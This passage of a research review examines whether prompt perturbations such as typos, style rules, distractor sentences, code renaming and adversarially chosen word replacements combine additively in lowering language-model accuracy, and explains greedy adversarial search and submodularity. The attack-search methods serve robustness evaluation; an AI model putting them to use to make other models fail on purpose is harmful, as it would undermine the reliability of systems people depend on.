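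Khojah and colleagues also found that the package list and the step-by-step request gave some of the worst scores when used alone, but adding them to the signature gave slightly better scores than the signature alone. Neither had a statistically significant effect overall, so this reversal could be due to chance.

The GPT-4.1 models may have avoided the shortfall because they had little to gain. GPT-4.1 solved 89.6 percent of the bare problems and at most 90.9 percent with any prompt. Jadhav and colleagues attribute the difference to OpenAI's training of these models to follow instructions, which could also explain why they handled the bare prompt well. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) repeated part of Khojah and colleagues' study and found that GPT-4o gained less from structured prompts than GPT-3.5-Turbo did, and sometimes lost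 accuracy. It did not test combinations.

### Single tests still give the wrong forecast

Jadhav and colleagues' practical warning holds even if the constraints do little harm. A team that tested JSON, the expert persona and moderate urgency separately would expect GPT-4o-mini to solve 140 problems with all three together, 20 more than it did. The team might keep the urgent wording because it added about 9 points when tested alone, but the same wording lowered accuracy by about 1 point on average once the prompt required a format.

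Their advice to prefer XML to JSON is also reasonable for these two models, because both were more accurate with XML under three constraints, by about 8 points for GPT-4o-mini and 3 for GPT-4o. They suggest a different reason, that XML interferes less with the other constraints. That holds for GPT-4o-mini, where the average interaction is +4.6 points with XML and +10.7 with JSON, but the reverse is true for GPT-4o, with +7.3 for XML and +1.1 for JSON.

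### Style rules that slightly lower accuracy

Some prompt constraints hurt accuracy by themselves. In *SWE-IF*, Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) added up to five style rules, such as a maximum line length, to existing programming tasks and tested 31 models. The rules covered how the code should look or be organised, not what it should do.

On real-world programming tasks, adding one rule reduced the number of correct solutions by an average of 2.5 percent, and adding five reduced it by about 5.8 percent. The rules came in random order, so the first should be typical of all five, and five separate losses would add up to about 12 percent, more than twice the combined loss. When the models received the rules one at a time during a conversation, the loss grew from 3.2 percent after the first rule to 9.3 percent after the fifth, also well below five times the first loss.

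The averages combine models that responded differently. Claude 4 Opus solved slightly more of the real-world tasks with five rules in the prompt than with none, while o4-mini lost 9.6 percent of its correct solutions. Zhong and colleagues used a language model to discard rules that were irrelevant or contradicted one already chosen, so their result doesn't cover prompts with conflicting rules.

Rules that seem compatible can still clash. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) gave models up to six style rules for short Python programs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to a maximum line length 97 percent of the time when it was the only rule, but 2 percent of the time when there were five others. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 99 to 20 percent.

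Another rule requires the code to include the MIT License notice, a standard legal text. A model that copies this notice in long lines would break the length limit, which may explain the collapse, although Harada and colleagues did not test this. The interaction is large, but it affects how often models follow a style rule. The share of programs that passed their tests stayed fairly stable as the number of rules grew.

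The proportional baseline multiplies the models' success rates on single rules. Its predictions for the share of programs that followed all six rules were off by an average of 31 percentage points. A forecast based only on the number of rules was off by 5 points, but it needed results from prompts with several rules.

### Changes to the program itself

The most direct test of sums comes from Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CodeCrash*. Their models read a short program and predicted its output. The researchers changed the programs in three ways that left the output the same:

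- renaming functions and variables with meaningless labels such as "Var_1"
- rewriting conditions in a roundabout but equivalent form
- inserting junk code that never runs or has no effect on the result

They tested 17 models on 800 programs from CRUXEval and 479 questions from LiveCodeBench. A language model wrote the CRUXEval programs, while the LiveCodeBench questions are based on human solutions to programming exercises. The table shows average drops in accuracy, in percentage points.

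| Programs | Renaming | Conditions | Junk code | Sum | All three | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRUXEval | 2.4 | 1.5 | 8.0 | 11.8 | 13.2 | +1.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 8.2 | 1.9 | 3.9 | 14.0 | 15.5 | +1.5 |
| Both | 4.6 | 1.6 | 6.5 | 12.6 | 14.0 | +1.4 |

Lam and colleagues call this a compounding effect because the three changes together lowered accuracy more than any one of them did alone, which is the weakest of the three claims. Their figures also support the stronger claim that the combined drop exceeds the sum of the single drops, but only by a small margin. The combined drop is larger than the sum in 27 of the 34 pairings of a model with a set of programs, including 12 where it is larger by more than 2 points. It is smaller than the sum by more than 2 points in three pairings.

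Measuring accuracy in percentage points rather than log-odds can't explain why the average combined drop exceeds the sum of the single-edit drops. Average accuracy fell from 59 to 46 percent on CRUXEval and from 54 to 39 percent on LiveCodeBench. These values are around 50 percent, where adding the single-edit drops in log-odds predicts nearly the same combined drop as adding them in percentage points.

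Meaningful names might help a model recognise junk code, so removing them could make the junk more harmful. Lam and colleagues use this idea to explain why junk code did less damage on LiveCodeBench, where functions have meaningful names, than on CRUXEval, where they are all called "f". The largest interactions fit this idea, since Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5-32B each lost about 8 points more than the sum of the single-edit losses on LiveCodeBench. But the average interaction is only 0.2 points larger on LiveCodeBench than on CRUXEval, and the gap should be clearly larger if names mattered this much in general.

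The three changes together lowered accuracy by at most 1.8 points on either set of programs for o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which reason at length before answering. With so small a drop, any interaction between the changes would be hard to detect.

Software companies also deliberately alter programs to make them hard for outsiders to understand. *More Context, Mixed Results* (2026) tested how well models could recover the original names from such code. A tool first replaced the names in each program, and the study then added encrypted text, rewritten control flow (the order in which the program's steps run), or both. Rewriting the control flow caused most of the loss in accuracy, and encryption caused little. The effects were "not perfectly additive", and using both did not always lower accuracy further.

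*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) similarly tests renaming, altered control flow and both together, and treats the combination as the hardest case. The name-recovery results are a reason to test that assumption, because they show that adding a second change doesn't always make a task harder.

### Random changes and long chains

In *Random Perturbation Attacks on LLMs for Code Generation*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on coding tasks with combinations of small random changes, such as altered capital letters and spaces. According to their summary, presented at the CAIN 2025 conference, the combinations were only marginally more damaging overall than single changes, with a "synergistic effect in specific scenarios". If several of the single changes substantially lowered accuracy, a marginal increase would mean that their effects overlapped. But the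 summary gives no accuracies and doesn't define synergy, so we can't tell from it whether any combination lowered accuracy by more than the sum of its single changes.

*Narrowing the Complexity Gap in the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Chen, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) introduces GeneBench, a tool that applies much longer chains of changes to make simple test programs more like real software. It uses 22 kinds of change, such as adding nested loops or moving a function into another file. Over many steps, it favours versions that are more complex but still readable, and discards any that fail the original tests.

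The finished programs had an average of 10.7 changes. Thirteen models predicted inputs or outputs, translated programs from Python to Java, or repaired faults. Their accuracy fell by an average of 14.5 points, which Chen and colleagues report as a relative loss of 35.2 percent. Programs that a model solved before the changes but not afterwards had an average of 12.8 changes, compared with 10.7 overall. We would expect this even if the effects only added together, because each extra change would give the model another chance to fail.

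Chen and colleagues also applied one change at a time, in three separate runs. They write that the models "produced almost the same outcome", presumably the same as on the original programs, and conclude that the combination of changes makes the problems hard. They give no accuracies for this test. If the total loss of 14.5 points were divided equally among 10.7 changes, each change would lower accuracy by 1.4 points, or about three of the 200 programs they took from CRUXEval. A loss that small could be described as "almost the same".

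Some steps in these chains depend on earlier ones, so researchers can't measure how much each step lowers accuracy alone. In one example, GeneBench turns part of a calculation into a new function and then moves that function into another file. The original program has no such function to move. For chains like this, researchers would need to measure accuracy after each step and compare versions of the chain with and without the later changes.

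## How does the damage grow as more edits are added, at random or by choice?

Random typos usually lower accuracy at a steady or slowing rate as they accumulate. Some other edits do little harm until there are many of them. Edits chosen by a search program can do much more damage than random ones, but a large difference can come from the selection alone, even if the edits never amplify each other.

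### What the shape of a curve implies

Suppose we add edits of one kind to every question, one at a time, and measure accuracy after each. In this invented example, three models all fall from 80 to 52 percent accuracy after four edits, but they differ in how much accuracy they lose with each edit.

| Number of edits | Straight line | Flattening | Sudden fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
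| 1 | 73 | 66 | 79 |
| 2 | 66 | 58 | 77 |
| 3 | 59 | 54 | 60 |
| 4 | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| Four times the first drop | 28 | 56 | 4 |
| Combined drop | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| Interaction | 0 | −28 | +24 |

If accuracy falls in a straight line as edits are added, each edit lowers it as much as the first did, so the effects add. If the curve flattens, later edits lower accuracy less, and the effects are subadditive. If accuracy drops suddenly after several edits, the effects are superadditive, and a test with one edit would miss almost all of the drop.

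Even when edits are unrelated, each added edit lowers accuracy by slightly less than the one before. Under the proportional baseline, an edit that lowers accuracy from 80 to 73 percent leaves 91.25 percent of the right answers. Four such edits leave 0.9125⁴ = 69.3 percent of them, so accuracy falls to 55.5 percent instead of the 52 percent that four 7-point losses would give.

Accuracy can fall smoothly as edits are added even if the model doesn't get gradually worse at each question. It falls steeply wherever the model's margin for the correct answer reaches zero on many questions at about the same number of edits.

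### Typos and padding

Romanou and colleagues tested Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B on prompts with increasing numbers of typos, and separately on prompts with increasing numbers of spaces, quotation marks or new lines at both ends. Adding typos lowered average accuracy almost steadily, while adding spaces or new lines mostly caused small fluctuations. Quotation marks caused the sharpest drops, which came at higher counts, so a test with one pair around the prompt could greatly understate the harm from several.

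Spaces may not be as harmless as this description suggests. With five characters added at each end, Qwen3-32B lost 5.4 points to spaces, 4.6 to quotation marks and 2.0 to new lines, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. Llama-3.3-70B lost 3.2 points to spaces and 6.7 to quotation marks, and gained 0.3 from new lines.

In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 18 open models at typo rates of 0, 10, 40 and 70 percent, where 40 percent means four typos for every ten words. They made the typos with MulTypo, a program that imitates slips on the keyboard layouts of twelve languages. For one model, Gemma 3 4B, they also compared these simulated typos with errors taken from Wikipedia's edit history.

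The table shows that comparison, averaged over English, German, French and Hindi. The starting point is the text with 10 percent typos, and the next two batches of typos are equally large. Their effects add if both batches lower accuracy by the same amount, so the interaction is the second drop minus the first. Some figures differ by 0.1 because of rounding.

| Task | Typos | Accuracy at 10% | At 40% | At 70% | First loss | Second loss | Interaction |
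|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems (MGSM) | simulated | 53.8 | 42.7 | 38.8 | 11.1 | 3.9 | −7.2 |
| Reading comprehension (Belebele) | simulated | 76.6 | 64.9 | 61.9 | 11.7 | 3.1 | −8.6 |
| Sentence logic (XNLI) | simulated | 55.8 | 49.3 | 43.2 | 6.5 | 6.1 | −0.4 |
| Translated MMLU (MMMLU) | simulated | 43.4 | 37.5 | 31.3 | 5.9 | 6.3 | +0.3 |
| Maths problems (MGSM) | Wikipedia | 53.3 | 36.2 | 16.4 | 17.1 | 19.8 | +2.7 |
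| Reading comprehension (Belebele) | Wikipedia | 73.1 | 63.6 | 52.7 | 9.5 | 11.0 | +1.5 |
| Sentence logic (XNLI) | Wikipedia | 57.7 | 50.2 | 38.8 | 7.5 | 11.4 | +4.0 |
| Translated MMLU (MMMLU) | Wikipedia | 37.8 | 33.9 | 30.5 | 3.9 | 3.5 | −0.5 |

With simulated typos, two curves are nearly straight and two clearly flatten. The flattening resembles the overlap in AutoEvoEval, where a second batch of plausible wrong options added little to the damage from the first. MulTypo never alters numbers, whether written as digits or words, so a heavily misspelled maths problem still contains its quantities. That may be why accuracy on MGSM levels off near 39 percent. MulTypo can also put a second typo into a word that already has one, which probably does less harm than misspelling a new word.

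With Wikipedia's errors, three of the four curves get slightly steeper. However, Zhao and colleagues note that some of these errors replace a word with one that has a different meaning, so part of the extra loss may come from edits that changed the meaning of some questions. The smaller interactions could also be due to chance, especially on MGSM, which has only 250 problems per language.

The harm from the first few typos depends on the model's size. In the Gemma family, a 10 percent typo rate lowered the smallest model's average score by 9.9 percent and the largest model's by 3.7 percent.

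A single model's accuracy may not fall steadily as edits increase. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) tested three models on legal exam questions with a typo every four, three or two words. Typos generally lowered accuracy, but for some models a higher typo rate did not always lower it further. GPT-4.1-nano's replies sometimes began with a remark about a likely typo, although the prompt asked only for the answer.

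### Does each typo act independently?

*When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) tested the shape directly, though on sentence embeddings instead of answers. An embedding is the list of numbers with which a model represents a text. The study fitted this formula to the quality that remains after an amount of noise ε:

quality = (1 − c) × exp(−(kε)^β) + c

Here c is the floor, k is the strength of the noise, and β determines the shape of the curve. If β is 1, each equal increase in noise removes the same fraction of the quality left above the floor, as in the proportional baseline. If β is above 1, quality falls slowly at first and then faster.

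For character noise, β was 0.958 (95 percent confidence interval 0.899 to 1.017), which is consistent with independent hits. For deleted words, β was 1.181 (1.028 to 1.334). Under the study's formula, a β above 1 means that the first few deletions do relatively little damage, yet the study concludes that they do disproportionate damage. The evidence is also weaker than the reported p-value of less than 0.0001 suggests, because the interval only just excludes 1, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02.

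If the fit is right, the damage from missing words compounds slightly, while the damage from typos does not. That would make sense if a sentence can lose one word without much harm, but not several. However, embeddings can change without changing a model's answer.

### Irrelevant sentences in maths problems

Some added text does little harm. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, filler lowered Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on GSM8K only from 84.5 to 84.0 percent, while swapping letters at the same severity lowered it to 56.9 percent. Irrelevant sentences do more damage when they look like part of the problem.

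*How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces GSM-DC, a test that controls how many irrelevant sentences a problem contains. In one problem, Arts Campus has three T&T Supermarkets, Science Park has one more Zion Market than Arts Campus has T&T Supermarkets, and the model must work out how many Zion Markets Science Park has. The distractor is that another campus has as many Zion Markets as T&T Supermarkets, which doesn't change the answer of four.

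The problems took two to five steps to solve and had between 1 and 15 added distractors, with 100 problems per condition. The strictest measure, step accuracy, counts a solution as right only if every equation in it is correct. On five-step problems, Grok-3-Beta's step accuracy fell from 43 percent with one distractor to 19 percent with fifteen, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26 to 2 percent. Both models lost an average of 1.7 percentage points per extra distractor.

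Yang and colleagues report that the error rate roughly follows a power law, growing in proportion to m^δ, where m is the number of distractors. With δ below 1, errors rise quickly at first and then more slowly. They give δ as about 0.49 for Grok-3-Beta on five-step problems, but that value can't hold over the whole range from one distractor to fifteen, because it would multiply the error rate by 3.8, from 57 percent to more than 200 percent. The actual rise, from 57 to 81 percent, corresponds to a δ of about 0.13.

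With that value, going from one distractor to two would lower accuracy by about 5 points, and going from fourteen to fifteen would lower it by less than 1. The effects would be subadditive within this range. But the experiment did not include problems without distractors, so we can't compare the total loss from fifteen with fifteen times the loss from one.

Training can change how much accuracy falls as distractors are added. Yang and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, on problems with many distractors. On problems of up to 15 steps, its step accuracy hardly changed, at 78, 79 and 76 percent with light, medium and heavy distraction. The same model trained with only a few distractors scored 67, 67 and 61 percent. On problems of 16 to 22 steps, longer than any in training, the accuracy of the model trained with many distractors fell from 23 to 15 percent as distraction increased.

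In *BanglaMATH* (2025), a set of school maths problems in Bangla, just two distractors lowered the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 by about 20 percent.

The damage depends on the kind of distractor as well as the number. According to *DAGGER* (2026), models made the most errors when a distractor gave a quantity for a related person or thing, such as another child's marbles in a question about one child. Error rates with these distractors ranged from 46 to 94 percent, compared with 24 to 81 percent when the distractor described an unrelated property. Models that reason at length did better overall but still lost 14 to 20 points. A curve that plots damage against only the number of distractors therefore averages over mild and severe ones, while an attacker would choose the severe ones.

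### How greedy search picks harmful edits

Random edits imitate everyday mistakes. Moradi and Samwald used them because the worst possible edits rarely turn up in ordinary text. Researchers who want to know how badly a model can fail instead let a program look for harmful edits, usually by greedy search:

1. Try each candidate edit on the question and score it by how far it lowers the model's probability for the right answer.
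2. Apply the most harmful one.
3. Score the remaining candidates again on the edited question.
4. Repeat until the model answers wrongly or the program has made the permitted number of edits.

Suppose a model gives the right answer to the octopus question a 90 percent probability, and there are three candidate edits. Edit A misspells "octopus", edit B misspells "hearts", and edit C replaces "How many" with "What number of". The numbers in this example are invented.

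| Edits applied | Probability of the right answer | Damage in points |
|---|---|---|
| none | 90 | 0 |
| A | 70 | 20 |
| B | 75 | 15 |
| C | 80 | 10 |
| A and B | 62 | 28 |
| A and C | 64 | 26 |
| B and C | 68 | 22 |
| A, B and C | 58 | 32 |

Greedy search applies A first. With A in place, B adds 8 points of damage and C adds 6, so the search applies B and then C. For three edits, it needs 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 trials.

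Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, ran such searches on 285 MMLU questions. They measured the probabilities that Qwen2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B gave to the four answer letters, and edited only the question or the instruction. Replacing words generally did more damage than changing characters. When they searched for edits that harmed one model, those edits usually harmed the other two about as much, and the difference rarely exceeded 5 points. So the searches mostly found edits that harm models of this size in general, rather than edits that exploit weaknesses specific to the targeted model.

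### Why a successful search doesn't prove amplification

Suppose a test has ten questions, and each question has ten candidate edits, exactly one of which makes the model fail. Making one random edit to each question causes the model to fail one of the ten on average. A search program, also limited to one edit per question, finds the harmful edit every time, so the model fails all ten. Accuracy falls ten times as far with the same number of edits.

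With three edits per question, adding up the average single effects would predict a loss of 30 points, but the search would again cause a loss of 100. The extra 70 points come entirely from the choice of edits. For a fair comparison, we would apply each edit the search chose to the same clean question on its own, add up the losses, and compare the sum with the loss from all the edits together.

Even this comparison is misleading if answers are scored only as right or wrong and the search stops as soon as the model fails. If the program needed two edits for a question, it had already tried every edit alone, and none had changed the answer. The single-edit drops for that question are therefore all zero and the combined drop is one question, so this search method guarantees a positive interaction.

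*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) used a greedy search to find typos that would change the answers of a model called Laya on 200 English and 200 Portuguese items. Some answers changed after one typo, and some of the Portuguese ones changed only after two. Each two-typo case is superadditive when answers are scored only as right or wrong, but only a comparison in log-odds could show whether one typo made the other more harmful.

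Even on that scale, the result would describe only the chosen edits. The program scores the candidates again after each step, so it tends to pick edits that work well with those already in place. The result can therefore prove that amplifying combinations exist, but not that they are common. A second group of questions with the same number of random edits would show what is typical.

### When each further edit adds less

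In the octopus example, edit C does 10 points of damage on the clean question, 6 after edit A, and 4 after both A and B. Each of the other edits also adds less damage when more edits are already in place. This property is called submodularity, which means that an edit never adds more damage to a set of edits than to a smaller set contained in it.

Submodular damage can't exceed the sum of the single effects, so one superadditive pair is enough to show that the damage isn't submodular. Here the single effects sum to 20 + 15 + 10 = 45 points, and the combined damage is 32.

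It also matters for the search. If B and C together did 60 points of damage instead of 22, greedy search would still start with A, because A does the most damage alone. With two edits allowed, it would choose A and B, which together do 28 points of damage, less than half as much as B and C.

Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, used submodularity to explain when greedy search works. They studied attackers who replace up to m words with near-synonyms to fool a classifier, which assigns a label such as "spam" to a text. They measured damage by the classifier's score for a wrong label. They showed that finding the best set of replacements is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. But if the damage is submodular and extra replacements never reduce it, greedy search always achieves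 at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the greatest possible damage.

The guarantee holds because each greedy step closes at least 1/m of the gap between the damage so far and the damage from the best set of m edits. Adding that whole set would close the gap. Under submodularity, the gains from adding each of its edits alone sum to at least the gain from adding them all together, so at least one edit closes 1/m of the gap or more. Greedy search picks an edit at least that good. After m steps, at most (1 − 1/m)^m of the original gap is left, which is always less than 1/e, or about 37 percent.

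### What Lei and colleagues proved

They stated two theorems, each about a simplified kind of classifier.

Convolutional networks score short windows of neighbouring words with a set of filters and keep only each filter's highest score. A second edit elsewhere in the text helps the attacker only if it produces a score above a filter's current highest. The theorem assumes that the windows don't overlap, that higher filter scores always favour the wrong label, and that every permitted replacement raises the filter scores.

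These conditions guarantee submodularity if each window contains only one word that the attacker can replace, with one possible replacement, but not if a window contains two such words. Suppose one window scores 1.5 and another scores 0, and replacing either of two words in the second window raises its score by 1. Either replacement alone leaves the highest score at 1.5, but both together raise it to 2. The second replacement adds 0.5 after the first but would add nothing alone, which violates submodularity.

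**Recurrent networks** read a text word by word and update a memory as they go. The theorem covers networks whose memory is a single number, with positive weights and an activation function (which computes each new memory value) that never falls and never gets steeper as its input grows. A change early in the text then has less effect if later words have already pushed the memory up. Common activation functions don't fully meet the steepness condition. ReLU gets steeper at zero, and the S-shaped functions get steeper until their midpoint.

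Lei and colleagues' theorems do not cover all of their own experiments, since one of their classifiers was a recurrent network with 512 memory units. Today's language models are even further from the theorems' assumptions, because their weights are both positive and negative and each word can change how the model processes the others.

The theorem for convolutional networks also leaves out the softmax, the final step that turns scores into probabilities. That step alone can break submodularity. In the earlier log-odds table, for example, the first of two equal edits lowered the model that started at 95 percent by 7.5 points, and the second lowered it by another 15.5.

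### How chosen edits accumulated in practice

Lei and colleagues compared three ways of choosing word replacements to attack a convolutional network. The gradient method estimates the effect of each replacement from the slope of the classifier's output and assumes that the effects add. Ordinary greedy search replaces one word at a time. Their own method picks the five most influential words and tries combinations of replacements for them. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded when the attacker could replace up to 5 percent or up to 20 percent of the words.

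| Texts | Gradient, 5% | Gradient, 20% | One word at a time, 5% | One word at a time, 20% | Five words at a time, 5% | Five words at a time, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 9.9 | 12.8 | 26.2 | 28.4 | 39.7 | 45.4 |
| Emails | 0.9 | 3.4 | 5.1 | 24.9 | 12.9 | 45.3 |
| Yelp reviews | 4.2 | 9.1 | 12.7 | 45.0 | 20.7 | 55.9 |

With ordinary greedy search, quadrupling the limit on replacements hardly helped attacks on news but made attacks on emails almost five times as successful. The email classifier was 99.1 percent accurate on clean texts, so it may have had large margins that only many replacements could overcome. News articles are long, and 5 percent of their words may already include most of the ones that matter.

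The gradient method did worst throughout. This doesn't prove that the effects of separate replacements don't add up, because gradient estimates can also be inaccurate for a single replacement. Lei and colleagues suspect that even near-synonyms are too far apart in the classifier's representation for these estimates to be accurate.

Trying combinations of five words worked best in every case. This may be because some replacements do harm only together, so a search that changes one word at a time could miss them. Lei and colleagues offer another explanation. They ran the classifier with a little random noise, which could hide the small gain from one word more easily than the larger gain from five. Running the classifier without noise would better test whether the words amplified each other.

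### Millions of possible chains

Unlike the sets in these theorems, chains of edits have an order. In 2020, Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni let researchers program their own string transformations and limit how often an attacker could apply each one. Ramakrishnan, Henke and colleagues studied attackers who apply a sequence of up to k changes to a computer program without changing what it does. Later studies of large language models, including Wu and Liu's on questions and Chen and colleagues' on programs, have instead built particular chains and measured the damage.

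Experiments can measure only a tiny share of the possible sequences of edits. The 22 edits in AutoEvoEval make 22 × 21 = 462 ordered pairs of different edits and 22 × 21 × 20 × 19 × 18 = 3,160,080 five-step chains without repeats. Testing all the five-step chains on the 237 World History questions would take about 749 million answers from each model. Wu and Liu tested five pairs and three longer chains.

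Greedy search would need far fewer answers. It would test all 22 edits, keep the most harmful, test the remaining 21 after it, and so on, for 22 + 21 + 20 + 19 + 18 = 100 chains and 23,700 answers. But six of Wu and Liu's eight models lost more accuracy to the rule-based chain than the sum of their losses to its five edits separately, so the damage wasn't submodular and the 63 percent guarantee wouldn't apply. The search could miss a far more harmful chain if that chain began with an edit that looked harmless alone.

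## What inside a model makes the effects of edits add or interfere?

The effects of small changes to text irrelevant to the question mostly add in log-odds. Interactions are more likely when edits damage words that the model has to combine to understand the question. Several mechanisms could produce these interactions, but nobody appears to have traced a pair of edits through a model to see which one does.

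### Adding up many small effects

Boix-Adsera and Tessler measured how much a model's answer shifts with many small wording choices. Each of their prompts starts with irrelevant text and ends with a question with two possible answers. In one version, the text is a 20-sentence story about a walk in the woods, and each sentence has ten wordings with the same meaning. The other versions vary the typos in the story, the animals in a list, or the values in a block of technical data. The questions are whether the model prefers the number 5 or 7, whether it is right to cause one harm to prevent five greater ones, and whether the model is conscious.

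The four kinds of text and three questions make 12 settings. For each setting, they gave 12,000 random prompts to each of 16 models and read off the log-odds of the two answers. They then gave every choice in every position a score and predicted the log-odds by adding:

predicted log-odds = starting value + score of choice 1 + score of choice 2 + ...

This sum explained a median of about 75 percent of the variation in log-odds (R² of 0.75) on prompts left out of the fitting. The figure ranged from about 30 to 99 percent across models and settings. The average was highest for the technical data and lowest for typos.

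The weaker fit for typos suggests that typos interact more than the other choices. The 12,000 prompts were more than enough to estimate the 120 typo scores, one for each of the six variants of the 20 sentences. Interactions probably account for much of the variation that the sum does not explain, although rounding in the models' arithmetic could also contribute.

In a random prompt, the effects of different choices go in both directions and largely cancel. To see whether the effects still add when they all go in the same direction, Boix-Adsera and Tessler ranked prompts by predicted log-odds and tested the top and bottom 100. The predictions often held far outside the range of the random prompts. The gap between the most extreme prompts was on average about ten times the standard deviation among random ones.

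In one example, Qwen3-8B read a six-sentence version of the story and then the question about causing harm. With the original wording, it gave "yes" a 6 percent probability. One set of rewordings raised this to 99.93 percent, an average shift of about 1.7 in log-odds per sentence. Another set lowered it to 0.000024 percent. None of the sentences mentions harm or anything else relevant to the question.

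### How large are the remaining interactions?

Boix-Adsera and Tessler also measured interactions directly. They made lists of ten animals with two possible animals in each position, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 lists, and ran all of them. They repeated this with 16 sets of animals and split the variation in log-odds into parts due to single animals, pairs and larger groups.

For Qwen2.5-7B, single animals accounted for 87.3 percent of the variation and pairs for another 9.5 percent, leaving 3.2 percent for larger groups. For Llama-3.1-8B, single animals and pairs together accounted for 95.2 percent. Results were similar for longer lists and for sentences with two wordings each.

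These percentages make the interaction in any one pair look smaller than it is. Ten positions form 45 pairs, so the average pair accounts for 0.2 percent of the variation and the average single position for 8.7 percent. But because variance grows with the square of an effect, a typical interaction between two swaps is about 30 percent as large as the effect of one swap. A test of two edits could therefore find a sizeable interaction in log-odds, positive or negative, even on a model whose answers to long prompts are close to additive. With many edits, positive and negative interactions tend to cancel.

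Another experiment came closer to stacking two different edits. Boix-Adsera and Tessler reworded the sentence around the animal list in 15 ways and tested the same 1,000 lists with each wording. Rewording shifted the log-odds for all lists by a similar amount and hardly changed the effects of the animals. The sum of individual effects predicted less well when an animal could appear in a list more than once, so effects may be less additive when the same edit is repeated.

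The main limit of these results is that none of the questions has a right answer. The story and the lists contain nothing needed to answer the questions, so changing them can't destroy relevant information, as a typo in "octopus" can when the question is how many hearts an octopus has. For most models tested on MMLU, unusual grammar and typos together lowered accuracy by less than adding their separate effects in log-odds predicts, so the additive rule may not carry over to questions that test knowledge.

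### Do two cues in a conversation interfere?

*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* found less-than-additive effects in film recommendations. The models recommended five films after a conversation that hinted at the user's race, gender or age, or at two of these. The study compared the plots of these films with the plots of films recommended after a neutral conversation. In three models, the change from two hints together was 28 to 38 percent smaller than the sum of the changes from each hint alone.

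The effects were closer to additive inside the models. The researchers recorded activations, the numbers a model computes at each layer as it reads. For Llama-3-8B with hints about race and gender, the best approximation of the change from both hints was 0.84 times the change from one plus 0.80 times the change from the other. Exact addition would give weights of 1 and 1. Across all models and pairs of hints, weighted sums of this kind left 30 to 42 percent of the combined change unexplained.

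Part of the shortfall may come from how the study measured changes in the recommendations. Almost any change to a conversation can replace a film or two, even if the model doesn't adapt to the hint. The sum includes this variation twice, while the combined change includes it only once. The list also has only five places, so a film chosen because of one hint leaves less room for films that reflect the other.

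A stricter test in the same study counted films that matched a stereotype and included the neutral conversation as a fourth condition. Only 3 of 180 comparisons showed a significant interaction after correction for the number of tests. The study is therefore good evidence that such hints rarely amplify each other, but weak evidence that they interfere.

### Adjectives that change direction

Malmqvist (2026), in *Investigating Linguistic Steering*, reports that adjectives in a prompt can amplify, weaken or reverse each other's effects on GPT-4o-mini's accuracy. Malmqvist inserted random sets of 100 common adjectives into prompts for 285 MMLU questions and estimated how much each adjective changed the chance of a right answer. The main evidence for interactions is a set of correlations between these effects. For example, "academic" tended to help on questions where "active" and "plain" hurt.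 These correlations don't establish an interaction, because two adjectives can have opposite effects on the same questions and those effects can still add exactly when the adjectives appear together.

Malmqvist's results on phrasing are more useful here. Moving the instruction with the adjective to the end of the prompt made many effects larger. With Llama-3-70B, "sarcastic" lowered accuracy by about 7 points at the start of the prompt and 26 at the end. Asking the model to act as an expert with the named quality reversed the direction of the effect in 9 of 25 cases, by Malmqvist's count. Most reversals involved effects of less than one point, which could easily be chance. An exception is "advanced", which lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy by 0.5 points in the original instruction and raised it by 4.9 in the expert version.

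### Words that work only in combination

The words of a question depend on each other more than a list of animals does. "NOT" has no use without the words it negates. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, tried to measure such dependence. They hid every possible combination of a question's words and recorded the log-odds of the right answer each time. For two words, the effect of the combination is:

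log-odds with both words − log-odds with only the first − log-odds with only the second + log-odds with neither

This has the same form as an interaction between edits, but it concerns whether words are present. Larger combinations have longer formulas of the same kind.

One of their questions asks which of four animals does not lay eggs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the prompt switched a model's choice from dogs, the right answer, to a wrong one. The effect of the combination "lay" and "eggs" hardly changed, from 0.62 to 0.61. But the effect of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" together fell from 0.52 to −0.06, so this combination stopped favouring the right answer.

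Qin and colleagues tested 50 open models on MMLU and a set of school science questions, using five prompt layouts that differed in details such as capital letters and separators. When a new layout changed the answer, about half of the important word combinations had the opposite effect, and fewer than 7 percent kept a similar one. Most combinations' effects changed substantially even when the answer stayed the same. The effects of combinations with many words were the least stable. Larger models were more stable overall, but mainly for combinations of few words.

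This is a reason to expect edits to interact. If changing the layout alters how a model combines words, a typo in one of those words may do more or less damage than it would in the original layout. Qin and colleagues changed only the layout, so they did not test the two edits together.

The formulas reproduce a model's outputs exactly by construction, whatever the model does internally. The strongest 3 to 5 percent of the combinations alone reproduced the outputs closely, which is better evidence that the combinations describe something real.

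### Damaging the same clue, or its backup

The effects of two edits can overlap because both edits damage the same information. If the model needs both "NOT" and "lay" to interpret the question correctly, losing either word destroys the information they provide together, and losing the other does no further damage to it.

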